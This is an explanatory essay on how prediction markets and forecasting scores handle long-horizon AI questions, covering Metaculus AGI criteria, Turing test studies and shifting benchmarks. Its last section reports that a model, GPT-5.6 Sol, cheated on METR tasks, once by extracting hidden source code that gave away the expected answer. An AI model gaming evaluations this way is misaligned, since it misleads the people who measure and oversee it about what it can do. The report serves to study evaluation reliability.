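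*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports an experiment in which long waits made prices only slightly less accurate. It used 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2, on events whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. Extending the wait from four days to two years cut the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 75% to 17%. But the average price error rose by only 0.72 percentage points, far less than the roughly 6 points that a theoretical model had predicted.

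The break-even formula helps explain how both results can be true. A trader who knew the event had a 5% chance and could safely earn 8% over the two years would have had no reason to sell Yes below 12 cents. The price stayed near 5 cents anyway, because nobody was trying to push it up. A long wait removes the incentive to correct a wrong price, but something else has to make the price wrong. Human traders probably make more errors than ten copies of a language model that have all seen accurate evidence.

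### A known deadline or an open-ended wait

A by-date contract can pay Yes holders early but pays No holders only at the deadline, so a long wait raises the price of Yes relative to No. Suppose a ten-year contract covers a milestone that has a 50% chance of arriving in time, with the same chance each year if it hasn't already arrived. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, Yes is worth 39.7 cents today and No is worth 30.7 cents. The two sides offer the same return when Yes costs 56 cents, six cents more than its 50% probability implies.

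Prices of yearly shares are similarly skewed toward early years. If a milestone is certain to arrive in either one year or eleven, with equal probability, the two shares offer the same return at 62 and 38 cents. Someone who read those prices as probabilities would think the early date was much more likely.

The problem is worst when the contract has no last date. Suppose it pays a dollar whenever the milestone arrives. If the milestone has a constant hazard rate h and money earns a return r elsewhere, the contract is worth h / (h + r) dollars today. When both rates are 5% a year, that is 50 cents, even though the milestone is certain to arrive eventually. The other side of the contract pays only if the milestone never arrives, which no one can ever confirm, so its owner can only hope to sell it to someone else.

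Yearly shares have one advantage over a date ladder. Suppose a market offers five possible years and a trader holds one No share for each of three of them. At most one of those years can be correct, so the trader is sure of at least $2. In some of its markets with several answers, Polymarket lets traders exchange such a set for $2 and Yes shares in the remaining years, which frees most of the money immediately. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain No shares in these markets stayed closer to a dollar, especially when there were many answers. The same exchange wouldn't work for No shares on a date ladder, because an early arrival would make all of them worthless.

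### Which platforms pay interest

Platforms can also pay traders for waiting. In October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions (*Great deal. Bad graphic design*). The rate had fallen to 3.25% by February 2026, and Kalshi's help page has since listed 3.50%. The offer covers all of its prediction markets, including those on AI, but only for eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. As of 20 July 2026, the brokerage Interactive Brokers listed a payment of 3.13% on contracts from ForecastEx, another American exchange.

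As of 15 March 2026, Polymarket paid 4.00% on 13 listed events, all about politics or war and none about AI. This reward may make its AI markets slightly worse, because a trader who holds both Yes and No on a listed event earns the 4% without risking anything on the outcome, and so has less reason to tie up money in an unlisted market. Gebele and Matthes raise this possibility but don't yet see it clearly in the data.

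In Maresca's simulation, paying interest at the same rate as a safe investment removed about 83% of the long wait's effect on accuracy. Traders put 62% of their wealth into the market instead of 17%. Real platforms, like the simulation, pay interest on a position's current market value, so someone who buys $500 of contracts and sees the price halve earns interest on only $250. The risk of losing interest this way matters less to someone who buys a No share at 96 cents, because that position is unlikely to lose much value.

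Even when an exchange pays interest, there is some uncertainty about what probability a long contract's price implies. Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement before 2031 was displayed at 62 cents on 28 March 2026. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere and Kalshi paid them 3.25%, they could all have agreed on any probability from 59% to 67% at that price. If they expected 10% a year from the stock market, the range was 49% to 84%.

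### When the winnings may be worthless

No interest rate can compensate a winner who is dead, or whose money has stopped being useful. Suppose a milestone has probability p and money is useless in a share q of the futures where it arrives. With p = 50% and q = 20%, 100 possible futures divide like this:

- In 50 futures, the milestone doesn't arrive and money is useful.
- In 40 futures, it arrives and money is still useful.
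- In 10 futures, it arrives and money is useless.

A trader has no reason to care about the last 10, because neither the winnings nor the money saved by not betting would be of any use. In the other 90, Yes wins 40 times, so a trader breaks even at 40/90, or 44 cents. The general formula is

break-even price = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

At q = 50% the price falls to 33 cents, and at q = 90% to 9 cents. A contract on human extinction has a q of 100%, so Yes is worth nothing however likely extinction is. More traders wouldn't fix this, because they would face the same incentive. A reader can't correct the price without knowing what traders believe about q. A price of 44 cents implies a 44% chance of arrival if traders expect money to keep its value, and about 61% if they expect it to be useless in half of the futures in which the milestone arrives.

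Very good outcomes have the same effect. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar after the milestone will matter less than a dollar now. Let m be the value of a dollar in futures where the milestone arrives, relative to its value where it doesn't. The break-even price of Yes is then pm / (pm + 1 − p). If p is 50% and a dollar will be worth a quarter as much after arrival, Yes is worth 20 cents. So a trader who expects disaster and one who expects abundance may both refuse to buy Yes, even if they are confident the milestone is coming. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may instead pay more than 50 cents at the same p, because they will need the money more after arrival. If a dollar would then be worth twice as much to them, Yes is worth up to 67 cents.

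Worthless payouts can also distort the timing implied by prices. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 40% chance of never arriving. If money would be useless in half of the futures with the early arrival but only a tenth of those with the late one, the break-even prices are 18, 33 and 49 cents. The later date would look nearly twice as likely as the earlier one. Long waits have the opposite effect, making early years too expensive, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

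Question writers can keep q low by choosing an indicator that would arrive well before any catastrophe. They can't do this for markets on the catastrophe itself. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several of these on Manifold, including "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" A reader replied that traders in many of these markets can't benefit from a Yes, so the markets work as polls in which people with more play money get more votes.

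### Scores have the same problem

Forecasters on a site such as Metaculus don't tie up any money, but they still can't benefit from a good score if the world ends. Suppose a site asks "Will the world end by 2050?" and a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance. If the world survives, an honest forecast gets a logarithmic score of ln 0.9 = −0.105, while a forecast of 0.1% gets −0.001. If the world ends, nobody calculates the scores, so the forecaster can get the best score by giving the lowest forecast the site allows.

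For a milestone that only sometimes leads to catastrophe, the forecaster wants to maximize p(1 − q) ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), where x is the reported probability. The maximum is at the break-even price from the formula above. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 50% chance, with q at 20%, does best by reporting 44%. A proper scoring rule doesn't fix this, because it guarantees honesty only if the forecaster cares equally about the score in every future.

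Metaculus once had a question on whether the site would still exist in 2030. According to the question's text, a forecast of 99% would earn the most points whatever the true probability, because a site that had closed couldn't take points away. The text also included a request to forecast in good faith anyway.

In a forum discussion of Metaculus's questions about global catastrophes, one user recalled that some forecasters had joked about giving low probabilities to extinction because they wouldn't receive a score if everyone died. Another thought that several of them weren't joking. The person who started the discussion had noticed that the site's forecasts were inconsistent. They gave a 1% chance that more than 95% of people would be killed by 2100 and a 2% chance that humanity would go extinct by then. Extinction would also mean that more than 95% of people had been killed, so it can't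 be more likely.

The same person also noticed that the ordinary median was much higher than Metaculus's own forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records. Perhaps the better forecasters had good reasons to worry less. They may also have cared most about points, or their skill at short-term questions may have made them underestimate unprecedented events. The incentive clearly favors low forecasts, but nobody in the discussion could tell these explanations apart or say how many people followed the incentive.

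### Paying in advance

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan, who thought it very unlikely, paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by that date. Paying first lets the person who expects the catastrophe spend the money beforehand, and the other person collects only if both are alive.

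The bet is also a loan, so we can't infer a single probability from its terms. If the world survives, Caplan earns about 5.5% a year above inflation for 13 years. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, the bet was attractive to him only if he thought the chance of catastrophe was more than 35%. If his alternative was 5% above inflation, a chance over 6% was enough.

Caplan also had to trust Yudkowsky to pay. An exchange would normally solve this by making Yudkowsky deposit the $200 at the start, but then he couldn't have spent the $100, so the advance payment would have been pointless. Such bets therefore suit acquaintances better than anonymous traders.

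A loan needs a repayment date, so it suits a by-date question. For a year-of-arrival question, the skeptic could instead pay a lump sum now and receive $1 every year until the milestone arrives. With a constant annual hazard h and a return r available elsewhere, those payments are worth (1 − h) / (h + r) today. With r at 5%, they are worth $20 to someone who thinks the milestone will never arrive and $6 to someone who expects a hazard of 10% a year, so both would gain from agreeing on a lump sum of $10.

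### Forecasting a later forecast

A participant in the forum discussion described shortening the wait by having people predict what probability forecasters will give, five years from now, to a nuclear war by 2100. That question would resolve in five years, and the next could cover the forecast five years after that. Each answer should match an honest forecast of the war itself, because a consistent person expects their future probability to equal their present one on average.

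Asking people to predict a later forecast needs an adjustment when the event is extinction, since only survivors can make the later forecast. Suppose the chance of extinction by 2100 is 10%, including 2% in the next five years. If humanity survives those five years, the correct forecast will be 8/98, or about 8.2%. Someone predicting the later forecast should therefore answer 8.2%. To get back to 10%, a reader has to multiply that answer by the 98% chance of surviving the five years and add the 2% chance of extinction during them (98% × 8.2% + 2% = 10%). Forecasters still have no incentive to report that 2% honestly.

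The chain also depends on what people expect the last forecast to be. If everyone thinks that later forecasters will say 1%, they can all earn good scores by saying 1% now, whether or not that is a sensible forecast. Some of the people predicting the later forecast may also still be around to influence it. The method works better when evidence about the milestone will arrive steadily, because later forecasters will know more and have less reason to copy the current number.

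This method works with either format. Traders would forecast the later probability of arrival by 2050 in a by-date question, and the later median year in a year-of-arrival question. Shorter links also reduce the effect of tied-up money. If money earns 5% elsewhere, the price of an impossible event can still be about 22 cents too high with a five-year link, compared with less than 5 cents with a one-year link.

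### Scoring forecasters against each other

With reciprocal scoring, which the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, organizers can pay forecasters as soon as all the forecasts are in, without waiting for the event. Two groups forecast the same question separately, and each person's score depends on how close they come to the other group's median. The hope is that careful people with the same evidence will reach similar answers, so that the best way to predict the other group is to work out the truth.

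This fails when the groups have different views. In the FRI study of disagreement about AI risk, the median skeptic finished at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, and each side understood the other's arguments well. If the organizers had scored each group against the other, the skeptics would have done best by answering 20% and the concerned participants by answering 0.12%. Assigning skeptics and concerned participants to groups at random would avoid this. But someone with an unusual and correct opinion would still lose points by reporting it, because the other group probably wouldn't share it.

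The method suits by-date questions, where each group has one median to predict. It also works for a median year of arrival, but for a full curve, forecasters would have to guess how the other group divides its probability among many years.

### Markets that resolve themselves

In a self-resolving market, the last forecast takes the place of the real outcome. Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen designed one in which people forecast in turn and see the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending, such as 10%. The organizers then score earlier forecasters against the last forecast and pay the last few people a flat fee, so those people gain nothing by distorting it.

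Suppose the last forecast is z. An earlier forecaster who reported x receives a score of z ln x + (1 − z) ln(1 − x). If that forecaster believes the probability is p and expects later forecasters to be honest and better informed, they expect z to average p, so reporting x = p gives the best expected score. Nobody knows in advance who will be last. Unlike participants in reciprocal scoring, each person can add what they know to the earlier forecasts.

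Participants score best by being honest only if they expect others to be honest. If everybody always reports 1%, the final forecast will be 1%, and anyone who reports something else will lose points. The design also requires later participants to have new information, which may be scarce for a question such as whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. Like reciprocal scoring, the design is easiest to use for a by-date question. In a year-of-arrival version, every participant would have to report a probability for each year, and the market could end before anyone with useful knowledge about a particular year takes part.

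## How have the long-running questions about general AI fared under their own criteria?

Two Metaculus questions, open since 2020, ask when general AI will arrive. Neither has resolved. About 1,800 people have forecast on one and about 1,900 on the other.

The older question opened on 18 January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defined AGI as a single system that can pass four tests that are easy for a typical college-educated person. Metaculus later renamed the target "weakly general AI", and the question now appears as Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

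The question can also resolve without the tests being run, if developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could satisfy the criteria. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so judges could decide in 2028 that a model from 2026 had qualified.

### Four tests and one system

The first test is a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, describes its finals as of 2018. The finals had four rounds, with four judges, four programs and four people. In each round, each judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person by text message. A program that fooled half the judges would win silver. The organizers dropped the judges in 2019 and then discontinued the contest.

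No program can win the Loebner medal now, but the words "of the type" in the question mean that an equivalent test would count. Metaculus' administrators have said they expect judges to be reasonably well informed and to try to expose the machine. Nobody seems to have given a current model a Loebner-style test with such judges.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had no such flexibility because it was about the medal itself. It opened on 24 September 2021, two years after the last contest, and its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on 27 October 2021, presumably because there was no longer a prize to win. Metaculus also had a by-date question on the general criterion, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution, with 791 forecasters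 and a community forecast of 60%.

According to the forum post, even a perfect imitation of a person would sometimes lose by chance. If each of four judges is equally likely to pick the program or the person, the program fools at least two of them, and wins, in 69% of contests. A much worse program that fools each judge 20% of the time would win 18% of its contests. The Metaculus question requires a system that passes "reliably" but doesn't give a pass rate or a number of contests.

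The second test uses Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The system must score at least 90% on a robust set. AI has probably met this criterion. *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, from gentic.news, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thinks GPT-3 had already passed the challenge. That doesn't show that GPT-3 scored 90% on a robust set, but language models have improved a lot since then. Any comparable dataset will do, so this criterion doesn't depend on one organizer. Metaculus resolved another of Anthony's questions, tagged with the Winograd Schema Challenge, as Ambiguous.

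For the third test, the system must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. Current models can read images and solve much harder problems, so they have almost certainly met this criterion too. However, the gentic.news article credits GPT-4 with "a 75% score on the SAT", which seems to confuse percentages with percentiles. The early text also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more. Later copies of the question omit this limit.

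The fourth test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game. The system must learn it from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. According to gentic.news, Mollick thinks an old Atari game is the only benchmark left. No developer seems to have published a serious attempt with a general-purpose model. If one did, people could dispute whether the model had "learned" the game as the test requires, because a language model has probably read guides to it and the criterion limits only hours of play.

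Finally, one unified system must do all four tasks, and it can't be "cobbled together" from separate parts for each. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress while playing the game. A single network trained on all four tasks would probably qualify, but a chatbot that handed the game to a specialized program might not. Nobody seems to have tried all four tests on one system.

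People disagree about which part is hardest. According to the forum post, it is the Turing test, because judges can keep probing any weakness they find. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bought No because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system.

### The stronger question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 23 August 2020, has harder criteria, and a single system must again meet all of them. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges can use images and sound as well as text. The system must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try. It must also assemble a detailed model car from the instructions, given suitable robotic hands.

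Current models are very good at exam questions and programming, so those two criteria look close to met, although the exam criterion sets a minimum score for every subject, which is stricter than an average. The Turing test and the model car both require someone to organize a trial. No company seems to have tried to meet both with one system, and few have much reason to.

### How the forecasts have moved

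According to the technology news site The Decoder, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026, when 747 people had made forecasts. The table gives more recent medians from Metaculus and from Longterm Wiki, a site that saves copies of Metaculus pages.

| Copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
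|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| Metaculus, 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| Anthony's question page, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | |
| Metaculus question list, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
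| Metaculus, undated, after 20 June 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The undated copy is probably the newest, because it shows 682 comments on the weaker question, compared with 617 on 20 June 2026 and 565 the previous October. At the earlier pace, 65 more comments would have taken about ten months, so they probably did not all appear before 26 July.

### Did forecasters change their minds about AI or about the tests?

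The median for weakly general AI moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, but the passage of time without its arrival could explain the whole delay, even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic. In August they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about a 34% chance of arrival before 20 June 2026. If forecasters had removed that 34% when nothing happened and kept the relative odds of later dates the same, the median would have moved to about May 2029. The actual median was June 2028, almost a year earlier. This calculation is rough, and it removes slightly too much probability because the question can still resolve to a date in the past.

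By the same method, waiting accounts for only about 14 of the 27 months by which the median for general AI, in the other column, moved between February and August 2025. The rest suggests that forecasters changed their views.

That change could be about AI or, as for some traders on "AGI When?", about the tests. Suppose forecasters give an 80% chance that a capable system will exist by the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 60% chance that someone will have tested it or declared that it qualifies by then. The chance of a resolution dated by the end of 2027 is then 48%, and the median date is just after the end of that year. If they raise only the chance of testing or declaration, from 60% to 75%, the chance of resolution rises to 60% and the median moves to before the end of 2027.

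Doubts about the tests can't easily explain the median's big early shift from 2050 to 2026. The Loebner Prize had already disappeared when the question opened. More people may have noticed this since then, but that would have pushed the date later.

In August 2025, forecasters put only 2.3% probability after 2200, though anyone who thought nobody would ever run the tests might have put a lot there. The low figure is weaker evidence than it seems that forecasters were confident someone would run the tests, because Metaculus could also resolve the question as Ambiguous, as it did with the medal. Forecasters get no score in that case, so they can consider only the futures in which the question gets a date.

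The latest move looks more like a change of view about AI. The undated copy puts weakly general AI nearly a year earlier than the forecast on 26 July 2026 did, and general AI nearly two years earlier. The stronger question doesn't involve the Loebner Prize, the SAT or an Atari game, so a new opinion about one of those tests wouldn't have moved it. Faster progress in AI is a simpler explanation for both shifts, though forecasters may instead have come to expect more generous judges.

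### A bet that comes with its own test

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor avoided some of these problems in a by-date wager, in which Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes some of the rules. The Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, will arrange the test, and no other Turing test counts. Three judges will conduct 24 hours of interviews by instant message, "as that concept is understood in the year 2001".

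Each judge spends two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the people. These rules specify most of what the word "reliably" leaves open in the Metaculus question. They also make the bet depend on one organizer, so Kurzweil could lose if a lab had a model that could pass but didn't let the foundation test it.

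Forecasters haven't agreed on the odds, even with a precise protocol. On 30 October 2025, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) showed a forecast of 85% from 525 Metaculus members. The following month, the Manifold page *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a related market on the same outcome at 52%.

Metaculus' own forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other. Its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) describes a similarly demanding test but sets no deadline. In October 2025, the median forecast was 10 May 2029 and the upper quartile was October 2033. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about a 54% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, which is close to Manifold's 52% and far from 85%. The tests are not identical, and only 175 people forecast on this question, so the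 question format may not be the cause of the difference.

The criteria for Manifold's "AGI When?", whose expected year has moved around so much, are less settled. Manifold offers both the Kurzweil–Kapor rules and a Metaculus question by Barnett as proposals for its "high quality, adversarial Turing test", in which participants must try to stop the AI from passing. In the copy from May 2026, the criteria were still a draft, and traders were asking when anyone planned to hold a test. The market on which model will pass first can be settled by an equivalent test if Long Bets no longer exists, a safeguard that the Loebner criterion lacks.

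### Why GPT-4.5's success settled none of them

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first convincing pass in the kind of test Turing described, where a questioner talks to a person and a machine at the same time. Their 126 students and 158 paid online participants took turns as the questioner and the human being questioned. After typing with both for up to five minutes, the questioner had to say which was human.

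Questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

In 1950 Turing predicted that an average questioner would eventually have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Questioners identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27% of the time with the persona and 64% without it, so both versions met his standard. If the persona version did as well against four Loebner judges, it would fool at least two of them in 94% of contests, but those judges would have had more time and more experience.

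| | Time for questions | Questioners | Organizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 study | 5 minutes, shared between person and machine | Students and paid online participants | University researchers |
| Loebner finals, 2018 | 25 minutes, shared between person and machine | Four expert judges | Contest discontinued |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours with each candidate | Three judges appointed for the bet | Long Now Foundation |
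| Stronger Metaculus question | 2 hours | Judges trying to expose the AI | Nobody appointed |

The questioners in the study often asked easy questions, and they made small talk in 61% of games. Those who said something strange, or told the machine to ignore its instructions, were right more often. The students also did better than the online participants: they mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 69% of the time, compared with 76%. Expert judges with two hours could use all the tactics that worked.

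More time alone may not be enough for people to identify the machines. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version of the study, includes 396 games of 15 minutes each, played by 205 online participants. Models also passed in these longer conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The games were only ten minutes shorter than a Loebner round, so a less demanding organizer might accept a similar result, but they were still far shorter than two hours with a well-informed opponent.

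Even a perfect Turing test result would have met only one of the conditions in either Metaculus question. By the time Jones and Bergen ran the longer games, OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5. Because the criteria require a single system, a lab can't combine GPT-4.5's conversation with a later model's success at an Atari game. If developers keep retiring models this quickly, someone who wants to resolve the question will have to run all the tests within a year or two of a model's release, or get the developer to vouch that the model can pass the rest.

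To pass the test, a capable model also has to hide what it knows. The forum post quotes Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot that won bronze in 2018, explaining that an exact answer about Norway's population would sound less human than "no idea". Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A lab could therefore build a system that outperforms people at most work without having any reason to teach it to pass.

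### Do forecasters answer the question in front of them?

The forecasters behind the median of September 2027 may be answering "When will AGI arrive?" according to their own idea of AGI instead of the written criteria. Metaculus lets users vote on factors that might affect a forecast. On 30 October 2025, the leading factor on Anthony's question was a war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. A joke about an AI studying art in Vienna had 22, and others concerned chip exports and electricity permits. None of the factors shown mentioned Winograd schemas, the SAT, *Montezuma's Revenge* or the missing contest. This is only weak evidence that forecasters ignored the criteria, since users who vote for jokes may still forecast carefully.

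Traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* openly disagreed about the criteria. The market's creator had deleted their account, and someone suggested resolving it by the Turing-test criteria of "AGI When?". Some traders rejected those criteria in favor of their own idea of AGI. One had just posted the GPT-4.5 study, so the choice of definition now mattered.

This confusion also affects forecasts that count from the arrival of weakly general AI. In the undated Metaculus copy, 357 people gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. If a system meets the criteria for weakly general AI only because a lab tries it on an old video game, the 28 months will start then, whether or not anything important has changed. Anyone who pictured a much more capable system when making the forecast will have estimated a different interval.

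The case for fixed criteria starts with the difficulty of defining AGI, which the early Metaculus text gives as the reason for using established benchmarks. With written tests, two people who disagree about the meaning of AGI can still forecast the same event. They can also compare a forecast from 2020 with one from 2026, as long as the wording stays much the same. Fixed criteria also keep people from deciding that a test never mattered once a machine has passed it, which is tempting with the Turing test.

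People can still argue about the definition when a question leaves it to experts. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 depended on "industry experts" agreeing that it had arrived. One trader wanted to bet but refused because they thought such experts were biased and wanted defined criteria instead.

Harder tests don't guarantee that a question captures what people mean by general AI, either. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%. Its creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop truly new abilities might still meet the stronger criteria. Only seven people traded, so the 76% is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable because a lab could train a system specifically for the listed tests.

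The decision to use fixed tests has held up better than the particular tests chosen. Anyone can still check the Winograd and SAT criteria, and forecasters have stayed interested in the question for more than six years. Only the Loebner criterion has aged badly, and it would have even if every forecaster had read it carefully. The medians are still a rough guide to how forecasters' expectations about AI have changed, but anyone who quotes September 2027 as the date of AGI omits that the question also depends on a chatbot contest and an Atari game.

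## What happens when the test changes before the question resolves?

When a contest shuts down, as the Loebner Prize did, forecasters can at least see that their test is gone. More often, a test keeps its name while its organizers correct or drop some problems or change the software that runs the model. A question that identifies the test only by name can then have two or three defensible answers.

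### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, attributes the two scores to two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

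Suppose a contract had paid out if any AI scored 85% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027. Astra's result would meet that threshold on one harness and fall well short on the other. Adding "on the Standard harness" or "on any harness whose results ARC Prize reports" would have made clear how to resolve the contract. Naming ARC Prize's leaderboard as the resolution source would not have been enough, because ARC Prize now plans to list both kinds of score there.

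A careful writer might have anticipated this by late July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and old messages summarized instead of deleted, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

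Either harness is defensible. ARC Prize wants every company's model to face the same minimal conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use. A question about which company is ahead should probably use ARC Prize's harness, and one about what people can do with a model they buy should probably use OpenAI's. The choice becomes a problem when traders have already bet on a question that doesn't specify the harness.

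Astra's score on the Standard harness also depended on reasoning effort. It was 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so a question about "Astra's score" needs to specify an effort setting or accept the best score from any setting. On the Provider Adapter harness, effort made little difference, and the lowest score was 96.7%.

"Human level" would have been a worse threshold than any percentage because it could mean different scores. It could mean 100%, since people can solve all of the games. But the score also depends on how few moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% might already be enough by that standard, although Astra earned it on a different set of games.

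A judge who relied on news reports could have missed all this. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admits that its launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

### FrontierMath loses seven problems

The problems themselves changed in FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The hardest problems make up Tier 4. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which cut the set from 50 to 43.

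OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra on Tier 4. If a question had asked when an AI would score 90% on the original 50 problems, it isn't clear that this score would count, or that any AI could have reached 90% honestly. If the answer key had marked every correct answer to the seven removed problems as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 43 out of 50, or 86%. If the 12 corrected problems had the same fault, the maximum would have been 62%. Not every error costs a point, so the true maximum was probably higher, but a forecaster who correctly expected excellent mathematics could still have lost because of errors in the answer key.

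The question doesn't specify which version of the test counts, or whether a corrected version replaces it. These details would matter less in a question about rankings. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the order of the models broadly the same. A bet on which company would lead would probably have had the same result on either version.

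Corrections can also change scores after a deadline has passed. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, as recorded in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch regraded the models' existing answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved that problem. The other was in a problem's wording, so Epoch reran the better models on that problem, and two solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points. A contract on scores at the end of 2025 could therefore have resolved No in the first week of January and looked wrong by the end of the month.

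A model can get two scores even on an unchanged set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an account of an earlier round of testing, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in one run. The model had also scored 13% in a run through OpenAI's web app, on a slightly different selection of problems. Across the two runs, it solved eight different problems (17%). A question with a 15% threshold would have needed the words "in a single attempt at each problem".

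### How long is GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon?

METR's 50% time horizon is like the 80% horizon in FRI's survey, except that the AI has to complete tasks of that length only half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

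How cheating is treated matters a lot. For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 / 10 = 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 / 6 = 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
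| Count it as success | 7 / 10 = 70% | over 270 hours | not given |

In the example, the model's horizon is below, exactly at or above 40 hours, depending on the rule. The real interval in the middle row is very wide because METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks after it excluded the cheating.

If a contract had asked whether METR would find a time horizon of at least 24 hours, traders on both sides could have quoted METR's post. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives an answer of No. But the interval under that rule includes 24 hours, and METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Some traders could have argued that METR hadn't measured the horizon and that everyone should wait for a better test.

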